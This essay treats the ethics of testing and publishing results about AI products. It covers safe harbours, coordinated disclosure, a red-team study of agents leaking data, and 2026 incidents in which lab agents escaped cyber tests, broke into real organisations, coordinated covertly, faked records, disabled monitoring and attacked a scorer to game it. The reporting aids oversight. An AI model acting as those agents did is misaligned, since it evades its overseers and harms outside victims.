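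Some tests could wrong people who have never used the product. Davidson and colleagues describe how users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had it turn photographs of women into sexualised images without the women's consent. Users generated at least 20,000 sexualised images of women and children in less than three weeks. An outsider has a strong reason to check whether xAI has stopped this, but if she tests Grok with a stranger's photograph, she risks creating a sexualised image of that person without consent. She could use a picture of herself instead. Some tests would be unacceptable with any photograph, such as those that try to produce sexual images of children, and generating such images can be a crime whatever the purpose.

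Southen therefore obtained his findings without authorization but without wronging anyone. The programme chair could justify publishing a paper like his without the waste argument, because there would be no wrong to outweigh. Publication might well encourage others to test products in the same way, but the incentive argument counts this against a paper only when the tests it encourages would wrong someone.

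### Whether a company may refuse to be tested

A company with a dangerous product has the most reason to refuse permission to test it. The Federation of American Scientists points out that AI developers advertise their models' safety based on internal tests that neither the government nor independent researchers can check. If developers can also forbid outside tests, the public has to take their word that the models are safe. Companies should therefore not be able to veto tests of their own products.

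Researchers who study discrimination have long tested employers without their permission. They send employers pairs of made-up job applications, identical except for a name that suggests the applicant's race, and compare the replies. This deceives the employers and wastes a little of their time. But if every employer had to agree first, those who discriminate could refuse, or behave well until the test was over. In 2020 a US federal judge considered a plan to test job websites with false profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. He held that merely breaking such terms was not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

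Someone who tests a chatbot under her own name deceives even fewer people than these researchers do. However, rejecting applicants because of their race is illegal, whereas many flaws in AI products are legal, so a tester of these products often has to appeal to the harm a flaw could do. Testers should also accept that the comparison has a limit. A researcher may send an employer an application that anyone could send, but this does not entitle her to break into the personnel office and read the files. Similarly, the argument covers sending prompts through an ordinary account, but not breaking into a company's servers.

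Critics could object that, by this reasoning, the moderators of r/ChangeMyView and the Linux maintainers had no veto either. The maintainers' work protects many people, so outsiders have a legitimate interest in how well they do it. But even if the maintainers could not forbid all scrutiny, one can still object to the Minnesota researchers' lies. The forum's members were not even under scrutiny, since the Zurich researchers used them as material for a study of AI.

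Companies have good reasons to restrict how people test their products and when they publish, not just a wish to avoid bad publicity. A criminal caught asking a chatbot for help with a weapon can claim he was doing research, and a real researcher's prompts may look the same to the company. Tests can expose customers' private data. If someone publishes a way to hijack an AI assistant, thieves may use it before the company can fix the flaw. These reasons hardly apply to Southen, who exposed no customer's data and whose results mostly gave readers pictures of film characters.

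### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who follow stated rules. The promise would have a legal part and a technical part.

Under the legal part, a company would not sue anyone for good-faith research. It would treat such research as authorised under the anti-hacking law, give up claims under the copyright law that protects digital locks, and waive any of its own terms that forbade the work. Under the technical part, the company would make reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts, explain how to appeal, and restore any account it had wrongly closed. Southen mainly needed the technical protection, since he could not finish his tests without an account.

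In return, researchers would test only the systems the rules covered, and would avoid disrupting them or looking at other people's data. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company must not be the only judge of good faith, a power Meta and Anthropic both reserved in early 2024. Otherwise, a company could withdraw the protection from the critics who needed it.

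They address the worry about misuse by basing legal protection on a later review of what the person did. A criminal posing as a researcher would have to show that he had reported what he found and followed the other rules. Judging conduct afterwards works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for protecting accounts, because by the time anyone reviews a conversation, the model may already have given dangerous instructions to the wrong person.

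To keep researchers' accounts from being suspended, Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profit groups approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's data on its users. But a freelance artist like Southen might have no institution to vouch for him. Alternatively, they suggest, a company could let suspended researchers appeal through an open and preferably independent process. A company could reasonably require advance approval for tests involving biological weapons and rely on appeals for tests involving cartoon characters.

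No company can promise that the state will not prosecute. In 2022 the US Justice Department said prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, a lawyer at the security company HackerOne, said this "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. For example, a study of whether a chatbot gives racist advice may have little to do with computer security. The European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further. By signing it, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised not to retaliate against independent evaluators who meet conditions much like those Longpre and colleagues proposed.

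Companies have otherwise adopted the proposal piecemeal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith researchers, and to support them if someone else does. Adoption is voluntary, and CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own programmes. OpenAI, for instance, selects the outside testers in its network and commissions their work.

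In March 2026, OpenAI began paying members of the public for reports of certain safety flaws (OpenAI, 2026). The programme covers cases where an attacker can reliably make someone's AI agent leak that person's data. It excludes jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its restrictions, though OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes on particular dangers such as biological risks. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm. The rewards may attract more testers, but researchers whose findings fall outside the programme's scope need protection more than they need money.

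### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise between secrecy and immediate publication. A tester tells the company about a flaw privately and publishes it later. Suppose a tester discovers that an AI email assistant sometimes shows her another customer's messages. She stops testing as soon as she has enough evidence to prove the flaw, tells the company what happened and how to reproduce it, and deletes her copies of the messages.

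The company then confirms it has received the report, checks the flaw and estimates how long a repair will take. The two sides agree on a publication date, and the tester keeps the details to herself until then. Once the company has fixed the assistant, she publishes her findings and the company credits her. If the date passes and the company has done nothing, she may publish anyway, perhaps without the details a thief would need.

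The deadline is essential because without it a company could block publication by postponing it forever. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks "only to coordinate on the timing", according to its policy as quoted by CyberScoop. OpenAI is more explicit about deadlines when it finds a flaw in someone else's software. Its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* allows it to publish without the other company's agreement if that company is unlikely to act or if the public interest requires it. Outsiders who find flaws in OpenAI's models could fairly ask for the same freedom.

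Coordinated disclosure was developed for ordinary software, which a company can often repair by changing a few lines of code. A flaw in an AI model may be much harder to remove. Marcus and Southen explain that a developer can't just delete a film from a trained image model. It would have to retrain the model at great expense or add filters, which tend to block harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. Ninety days might not be enough to fix such a flaw. Several companies' products may also share a flaw, so telling only one company could leave the others' customers exposed. Marcus and Southen, for example, got similar copies from OpenAI's DALL-E 3.

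How long a tester should wait before publishing depends on what publication would let other people do. A flaw that lets people steal email is worth keeping quiet until the company has fixed it. Southen's discovery was different because anyone could already type the name of a film into Midjourney. A delay would have protected little besides Midjourney's reputation, and artists and studios would not have known that the service was copying their work.

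### Volunteers and bystanders in Agents of Chaos

Researchers can avoid many of these disputes by building their own test system and inviting people to attack it. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues did this for *Agents of Chaos* with six AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. They gave the agents email accounts, file storage and access to a private chat server, and ran each one on an isolated virtual machine. Over two weeks, twenty volunteer AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

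They often succeeded. A researcher with no authority over one agent got it to give him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and the full text of nine. Another agent revealed its fictional owner's bank details. When a researcher asked an agent to keep a secret, the agent wiped its own email setup to protect the secret and reported that the secret was gone, but the email containing it was still in the online mailbox. The agents resisted other attacks. For example, they refused to forge an email's sender or alter stored messages.

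Like Southen, the researchers showed that failures could happen, but not how often they would. They had also ignored the security advice for OpenClaw, the open-source software behind the agents, which is not meant to be shared by people who may not trust one another. A more careful owner might have had fewer problems, but people do set up software carelessly, so the results are still a useful warning.

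The volunteers knew they were dealing with AI agents and had agreed to test them, unlike the Linux maintainers, who never had a chance to consent. But the volunteers' consent did not cover everyone the agents affected. One agent named six researchers without their permission in a report it published on the chat server and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents also disclosed the emails of people who may not have agreed to it.

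The most troubling test came after the two weeks ended. A researcher posed as an agent's owner and told it that a man was threatening the owner and all Jews. She asked it to spread the warning as widely as possible, and it emailed everyone on its mailing list and others. The man had a biblical villain's name, so the message probably defamed no living person, but a recipient might have taken the threat seriously. Several participants wrote to ask about it within minutes.

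These wrongs seem too small to justify rejecting the paper, particularly since Shapira and colleagues describe them openly. But although the agents ran on isolated machines, they could still send email and post in public. The researchers could have let them email only volunteers and post only on a private copy of the social network. They would then have missed some outside reactions, such as when a stranger's agent put one of theirs on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password, but nobody outside the study had agreed to help with it.

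## AI agents that entered real systems during tests in 2026

In *Agents of Chaos*, AI agents emailed strangers because the researchers had left the agents free to do so. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more serious incidents, in which their agents had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests that the companies thought they had sealed off from outsiders. Neither company planned the break-ins, but the incidents produced evidence about AI behaviour that no ethics committee would have let researchers collect, and the affected organisations had never agreed to take part.

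### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can now use, and the other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. OpenAI turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking so it could measure the models' full ability. It ran the models as thousands of separate agents.

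The agents found a way to leave one another messages, and then a way to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they got into parts of Hugging Face's internal systems, took credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, after a separate alert, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

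OpenAI's August technical report makes it hard to attribute this to bad luck. In May, an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again within about a day. In the report, OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for such incidents had not grasped the significance of the message board, and that "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response.

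A researcher who continues an experiment after warnings like these is much more responsible for the harm than someone who had no warning, even though she did not choose it. The findings are therefore tainted, although negligence is a lesser wrong than the deliberate deception in the Zurich experiment.

### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited in METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models'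 written reasoning.

The investigators could not have read all this in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis and checked what they could. To see whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. They acknowledge as a weakness that the analysing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents sometimes described malicious acts too charitably, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents had lied.

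About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI (2026) had said in July that the models broke in to obtain the solutions to the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got each one. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could simply have submitted their answers.

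This correction matters in practice because guarding answers better would not be enough. The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked outputs. The fakes investigators found were small and obvious tests, and Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Still, a lab that relies on such records to supervise its agents now knows that agents may tamper with them.

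OpenAI controlled much of what the investigators could report. It chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events in May and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, none of which covered whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The investigators could not run the research model, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. But investigators who depend on invitations have a reason to be gentle, and these investigators admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

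OpenAI's own report has gaps too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the report omits the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents and is less technical than the account Hugging Face published a month earlier.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three cases it found, in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January. In each case the model was supposed to find a hidden piece of information in a made-up network. An outside firm had built the tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake left them connected.

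Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program on a public software site. The program was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

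In July Anthropic attributed these events mostly to faulty test environments, and wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. It revised this account in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and altered the evidence available to the model. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model had written. Someone who read only the July account might have thought that better-sealed tests would solve the whole problem.

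Anthropic later simulated the Mythos 5 incident, and the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Researchers can therefore now study this behaviour without an outside victim, though perhaps not perfectly. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet.

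Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a test that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Its researchers learned what to look for from the incidents. Findings like these can pass the last-resort condition when a lab discovers them and fail it a month later, once someone has built a safe version of the test. That is a good reason to publish the original findings quickly, but it doesn't justify letting another agent into real systems.

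### What the affected organisations were asked

Hugging Face had some control over what the public learned because it announced the intrusion first. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's description of the break-in, and Hugging Face's chief executive supplied a friendly statement for OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's agents also used the accounts of people who had no such role in the disclosure. The agents stored material in an account on another service, which the technical report calls only "Organization 1".

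The organisations in Anthropic's cases had less say over publication. Anthropic identified the first three incidents on Friday 24 July, tried to notify the organisations on Monday, and published on Thursday while still trying to reach one of them. The two it had reached had not noticed the break-ins. Waiting over the weekend to notify them is hard to defend if any of the stolen credentials still worked. Anthropic did not name the organisations and withheld most of the transcripts to protect them, though it later released the one in which Mythos 5 published the malicious program. In its July announcement, Anthropic mentioned helping the organisations with repairs, but not asking whether they agreed to publication. By September it had notified everyone affected.

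### Whether an accident can pay

The incentive argument can apply to accidents too, because what a lab gains from them can affect how much it spends on preventing them. The incentive is less direct than in the Zurich case, where the researchers ran their experiment to get a paper, since no lab lets its agents attack another company in order to write a report about it.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a break-in from 10% to 2%. If a break-in would cost the lab $20 million, the precaution saves it $1.6 million on average and is worth buying. Now suppose a break-in would also bring the lab benefits worth $10 million, in the form of useful data and a reputation for powerful models and honest reporting. The precaution then saves only $800,000 on average, so a lab that cared only about money would skip it. The chance of a break-in would then stay at 10%, even though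 the lab would still lose $10 million overall if one happened.

Some of the gains from such incidents are real. In its announcement, OpenAI referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", a fair warning that could also appeal to customers who want a capable model. Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI's openness as an excellent precedent. Accidents at other companies also helped Anthropic design valuable research. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. Anthropic then tested the model in simulations based partly on OpenAI's break-in and on a separate incident that British government testers had reported. The model attacked simulated outside systems to succeed at its tasks.

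The losses were probably larger. OpenAI shut down its research model and stopped training it, and Anthropic paused some of its training for several weeks. However, a lab will weigh the harm to Hugging Face or to the people whose records Opus 4.7 deleted only if it has to pay for that harm or cares about it anyway.

Suppressing the findings would be a poor remedy. The lab would still have the data and could use them privately, while its competitors would not be warned. After OpenAI published, Anthropic found break-ins it had missed for months and told victims who had not noticed them. So *n*, the number of further violations that publication causes in the earlier formula, may well be negative here. It would be better to make labs compensate those they harm and share the evidence with outside researchers, so that they gain no private advantage from an accident.

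### How aviation investigates accidents

Aviation has a system that AI companies could partly copy. In the United States, an airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, of any accident and of certain serious incidents. It must also preserve the wreckage and records. The airline and the manufacturer can supply experts, but the board decides what to investigate and writes the conclusions. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main international agreement on civil aviation, the only purpose of a safety investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability.

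Courts can still assign both. American law bars people who sue for damages from using the board's report as evidence, but they can use the investigators' factual records and any other evidence they find. NASA also runs a confidential scheme for reporting mistakes. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

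In July Anthropic called its approach a "blameless postmortem". Like an aviation investigation, it avoided assigning blame, but Anthropic was investigating itself. By September it had signed an agreement that gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic had already found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts to share with METR, so the prospect of an outside investigation was useful before the investigation began. But METR still depended on Anthropic's invitation. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies log all such incidents and that independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the company's investigation.

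A duty to report matters even more for AI than for aviation, because an airline cannot hide a crashed plane, whereas two of Anthropic's victims did not know anything had happened. California already requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. However, the law counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, so a company may not have to report a break-in that only exposes data. A better rule would require a report whenever an agent enters an outsider's system without permission.

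A candid report could teach criminals how to repeat the attack or reveal a company's trade secrets. OpenAI cited commercial secrecy for several of the redactions in METR's report. But investigators can see everything and publish only part of it. The aviation board, for instance, is not allowed to release cockpit voice recordings but can publish transcripts of the relevant parts. An AI investigator could similarly withhold the details of a flaw until someone has fixed it, as in coordinated disclosure.

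### California's suit and the fear of saying too much

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state's complaint cites as evidence OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. A cautious lawyer might conclude that OpenAI should have said less. This resembles the fear that criticism of Facebook would lead companies to hide their experiments, although a court can do a company much more harm than an angry editorial can.

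But California is also suing OpenAI over a lack of candour. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has been transparent and has published technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. If the state's allegations are true, disclosing more would have left OpenAI in a better position.

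The timing of OpenAI's disclosures gives some reason to doubt that the threat of liability stops companies from disclosing findings. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August, and OpenAI published its technical report two days later. OpenAI was already under investigation when it made the October disclosure that California now cites. The threat may still have affected what it left out. Its report mentions that outside experts had been hired to assist its lawyers, an arrangement companies often use to keep findings confidential in court. Nobody outside the company can tell what it would have published without the risk of a lawsuit.

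As a compromise modeled on aviation, a court could refuse to admit an official safety report as proof of fault but still let the state obtain the underlying records and question the staff. The American aviation rule applies to suits for damages, so it would have to be broadened to cover a case like California's, which seeks a court order and OpenAI's profits. The law should also punish concealment more severely than the accident. Otherwise, a lab that discovers a break-in its victim has not noticed could save money by keeping quiet.

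### What labs owe the victims and the public

A lab has a duty to warn victims privately as soon as it has good reason to think its agents entered their systems, even if it does not yet know how or why. Victims need to learn quickly which data and credentials the agents took so they can limit the damage. The lab should later give them the parts of the transcripts that concern them. This duty does not depend on the incident's scientific interest or the lab's plans to publish.

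The victims should also be able to decide whether the lab names them, and to check a draft for details that could expose them to another attack. But they should not be able to keep the incident secret, because a company embarrassed by its weak passwords might prefer silence while other companies remain exposed to the same agents. Anthropic was therefore right to publish before it had reached every victim, since it named none of them and withheld the transcripts that could have identified them.

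A lab should publish a report when a break-in reveals a danger that other people may face, or shows that something the lab said about its safety was wrong. Both were true at OpenAI and Anthropic. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and fails, an entry in a log that regulators can inspect would usually be enough, though the public should still know how often this happens. The first report should come within days, even if the lab has to correct it later, as Anthropic did. The lab should also say what it knew beforehand and who limited the investigation.

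If a lab uses the evidence in its own research, it should let outside researchers study it too, because the lab did nothing to deserve exclusive use. This applies to the records of what the agents did, but not to what they took. OpenAI has no claim to Hugging Face's private code and should delete its copies once investigators and the courts no longer need them.

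## How AI conferences, journals and labs should treat such results

A lab whose agents break into another company can publish its own report, but most researchers need a conference or journal to accept their work. The people who run these venues therefore often decide whether researchers benefit from findings they obtained wrongly. The table compares the main cases, starting roughly with the most serious wrongs.

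| Case | Wrong | Still going on? | Intent | Could ethical research replace the finding? | Who gains from publication | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dachau data | Torture and killing | No | Deliberate | Mostly | Later scientists, not the killers | Decades of use, then refusals |
| Transplant papers | Taking prisoners' organs | Disputed | Deliberate | Mostly | Surgeons still at work | About a tenth retracted |
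| Break-ins by AI agents | Theft and deletion of data | Could recur | Negligence | Only after the first discovery | The lab, a little | Reports by the labs |
| Internet census | Hijacking 420,000 devices | No | Deliberate | Yes | An anonymous hacker | Free release online |
| Encore | Exposing visitors to possible reprisals | Others can reuse the technique | Known risk, no wish to harm | Partly | The researchers | Publication with a critical statement |
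| Zurich accounts | Lying to a forum | No | Deliberate | Yes, for the main claim | The researchers | No formal publication |
| Linux patches | Deceiving maintainers | No | Deliberate | Yes | The researchers | Withdrawal |
| Facebook study | Altering feeds without consent | Company tests continue | Deliberate | Probably | The researchers and Facebook | Publication, then an expression of concern |
| Midjourney tests | At most a breach of terms | No | Deliberate | No need | Artists and studios | Publication, and bans for the tester |

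The treatment of unethical studies has not matched the severity of the wrong. Scientists cited the Dachau data for decades, and most of the suspect transplant papers are still in the literature, but the far milder Linux and Zurich studies were never formally published. In both of those cases, someone had the power to penalize the researchers before publication. Linux's developers banned a whole university, and Reddit threatened legal action. The executed prisoners had no such defenders, and most criticism of the transplant papers came years after they were published.

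The programme chair should ask whether someone could get the finding ethically and whether publication would reward the wrongdoers. Copying the pattern above would instead favour victims with good lawyers. The answers differ for the Zurich experiment and the labs' break-ins. Volunteers could have tested the Zurich draft's main claim, and publication would have rewarded the researchers, who wanted a paper. In the break-ins, nobody had thought to build a safe test of what the AI agents did until the agents had done it, and the labs probably lost more than they gained.

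Intent matters less for publication than for blame. If an OpenAI employee had sent the agents into Hugging Face on purpose, other companies would have needed the warning just as much. But intent is still relevant to incentives, because the threat of losing a paper is most likely to deter someone who would do wrong to get one.

All nine cases in the table became controversies. The table leaves out any covert study that a conference accepted without anyone noticing, so it can't show how venues usually behave.

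### What the current rules require

Three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, mainly ask whether researchers followed their own institution's procedures. The code of ethics in the current NeurIPS handbook (2026) applies this requirement whenever "a technical system" interacts directly with human participants, so it covers a disguised chatbot. Researchers whose institution has no formal process may use an informal one, such as peer review. Researchers who create a dataset about real people should ask for explicit consent "or explain why they were unable to do so". The code sets no standard for this explanation. The team behind the chair's paper could write that people behave differently when they know they are being studied, and a lenient reviewer might accept that.

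If reviewers flag the paper, ethics reviewers advise the programme committee, which makes the decision. NeurIPS (2026) describes their work as "not a disciplinary or punitive process" in its call for ethics reviewers. The committee may reject a paper that grossly violates the code, but when it did so in the past, it invited the authors to revise and resubmit. Researchers can add a missing privacy safeguard in a revision, but if they deceived 400 people, they would have to run the study again with consent. NeurIPS can also revoke a publication and inform the authors' institutions, so it has enough power to deal with a covert study, but it has no stated policy for one that is scientifically sound.

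ICML's *Research Ethics* also does not say what should happen after reviewers flag a problem with consent or terms of use. ICML asks for evidence that a study of people had its institution's approval or qualified for an exemption. A decision like Cornell's, that the Facebook study needed no review, would apparently be enough.

ICLR's code of ethics is more demanding in principle. It requires researchers to go beyond what the law requires, take precautions against "data collected without consent", and undo or reduce any harm they cause unintentionally. The conference may refuse a paper "at any point" if it violates the code. But ICLR last reviewed the code in August 2020, and an ethics statement is optional in submissions for 2027.

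The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences publish much of the research on language models, is the strictest about consent. Kokil Jaidka, who co-wrote its rules, also analysed the Zurich comments. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) classes failing to obtain informed consent, or to debrief participants who were not told everything, as a breach of scientific integrity, as it does fabricating data. The association can respond with a public correction or, rarely, a retraction. It would apparently treat a covert study as misconduct even if the data were accurate.

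In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) advise reviewers that an inadequate consent process does not in itself justify a full ethics review, and that they should raise it with the authors instead. Reviewers had been flagging too many papers, often without giving a reason. The advice makes sense when a paper merely fails to say how annotators agreed to take part. But for the chair's paper, it would leave an ordinary reviewer to resolve a serious wrong with the authors, unless she decided that the case needed "a deeper look".

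ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that authors' answers to a checklist, including how they collected their data, would appear with each accepted paper, so readers can see what authors told the reviewers. Misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. If PNAS had published a similar checklist in 2014, readers could have compared the Facebook authors' claim of informed consent with a specific account of what users had agreed to.

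The computer security conference USENIX Security has the most carefully considered policy on work like the Linux experiment. In its 2025 guidelines, the conference acknowledges that not publishing completed research is sometimes the most ethical choice. It says researchers who test a live system without consent should explain why they had to, and those who break terms of service should justify doing so. Researchers should also debrief anyone they deceive, even mildly. Under the guidelines, a university committee's approval is not enough to establish that the work is ethical. The conference also considers it unethical to foresee a harm, run the experiment anyway, and then advise others on how to avoid that harm.

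These are suggestions, and the conference has struggled to make researchers take them seriously. For its 2026 conference, USENIX (2025) rejected without review any paper that lacked a discussion of ethics. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) drops this requirement for 2027, though the organisers still recommend a discussion and may reject papers on ethical grounds.

Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues suggest why a compulsory ethics section might disappoint. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, they analysed 99 calls for papers from the four top security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers, ten senior and ten junior. One conference chair said almost everyone hated the requirement. Two junior researchers mentioned reusing text from other papers or having a language model write the section. Another interviewee knew of a paper that one of the four conferences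 rejected on ethical grounds and another accepted.

Researchers can also bypass conferences by posting a paper on a preprint server without peer review. The main server for AI papers checks whether submissions meet scholarly standards, but its examples of reasons to decline one do not include missing consent. It can withdraw a paper that violates its policies, but otherwise treats posted papers as permanent. SocArXiv, a server for social science, rarely approves withdrawals and does not withdraw papers at the request of journal editors, according to its *Moderation Policy* (2025). A conference can therefore refuse to endorse a covert study, but usually cannot keep the result from the public.

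### AI-written papers at ICLR workshops

Peer reviewers can be research subjects too. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) describes a test of whether papers written entirely by AI could pass peer review. ICLR's leaders, the organisers of one of its workshops and an ethics committee at the University of British Columbia agreed to the test in advance. The organisers told reviewers that three of the 43 submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. One of the three scored above the average needed for acceptance, and Sakana AI withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

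Another company, Autoscience, said that ICLR workshops had accepted papers by its own AI system before Sakana AI's. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* mentions that the organisers gave Sakana AI permission, but mentions no permission for Autoscience. According to AI News, Autoscience withdrew its papers to prevent "unnecessary controversy" while conferences worked out their rules. These reports don't establish that Autoscience failed to ask permission. If it didn't ask, its reviewers spent their time on a secret experiment that had little scientific advantage over the open one. Sakana AI's reviewers were harder to fool because they had been warned that one paper in 14 might come from an AI, which made its result more convincing.

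The open test had limits that secrecy would not have removed. People had picked the AI's three best papers, and workshops like this one typically accept 60% to 70% of submissions. ICLR has since required authors to disclose how they used AI. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids interfering with peer review by creating fake identities, which would rule out many covert tests of its reviewers.

Conference organisers themselves sometimes deceive reviewers. ICML hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, so that an AI asked to write the review would include telltale phrases. Semafor reports that this caught about 2% of authors breaking a ban on AI in the reviews they were required to write, and that ICML rejected their own papers. NeurIPS tried something similar, and The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* quotes critics who thought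 it eroded trust.

The trap is easier to defend than a covert experiment because it enforces a rule, and a reviewer who reads the paper herself loses nothing. The organisers would find it harder to defend using such traps to study reviewers in general. NeurIPS seems to recognise the difference, since its chairs need an ethics committee's approval to run experiments on the review process.

### What a venue can do with a tainted paper

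A journal can spend months on a difficult case. At NeurIPS, the main ethics review period in 2026 lasted two weeks, and each ethics reviewer could be assigned up to five papers. Conference chairs therefore need to know their options before such a paper arrives.

Rejection is the simplest response. It takes away the reward of publication, and most of the researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed favoured it even for very important results. The interviewees may care more about ethics than other researchers, since they agreed to be interviewed about it. A former chair reasoned that people willing to act unethically have no reason to hold back if conferences never reject anyone for it. The usual objection is that authors will publish elsewhere, but two interviewees thought that papers in lesser venues had little impact and did not help careers.

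One junior researcher disagreed with the majority. He argued that if a conference rejects a paper that reveals a danger, only its authors can work on a remedy, whereas publication would lead many people to work on it. Rejection could also encourage concealment, because the chair knows about the missing consent only from the paper's own methods section. If she rejects every paper that admits a wrong, the next team may leave the admission out. A venue can reduce this temptation by treating concealment as a separate and worse offence, and by retracting any paper found to have concealed a wrong.

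Accepting the paper with a critical statement, as SIGCOMM did with Encore, avoids both problems. Readers get the finding and the objection together, and other researchers learn which methods reviewers consider unacceptable. But some of the senior researchers in the interviews feared that it would set a precedent, and one pointed out that the authors' preprint often circulates without the statement. The authors also still get a publication, and for someone seeking a job, an accepted paper with an embarrassing note on its first page may be much better than no paper.

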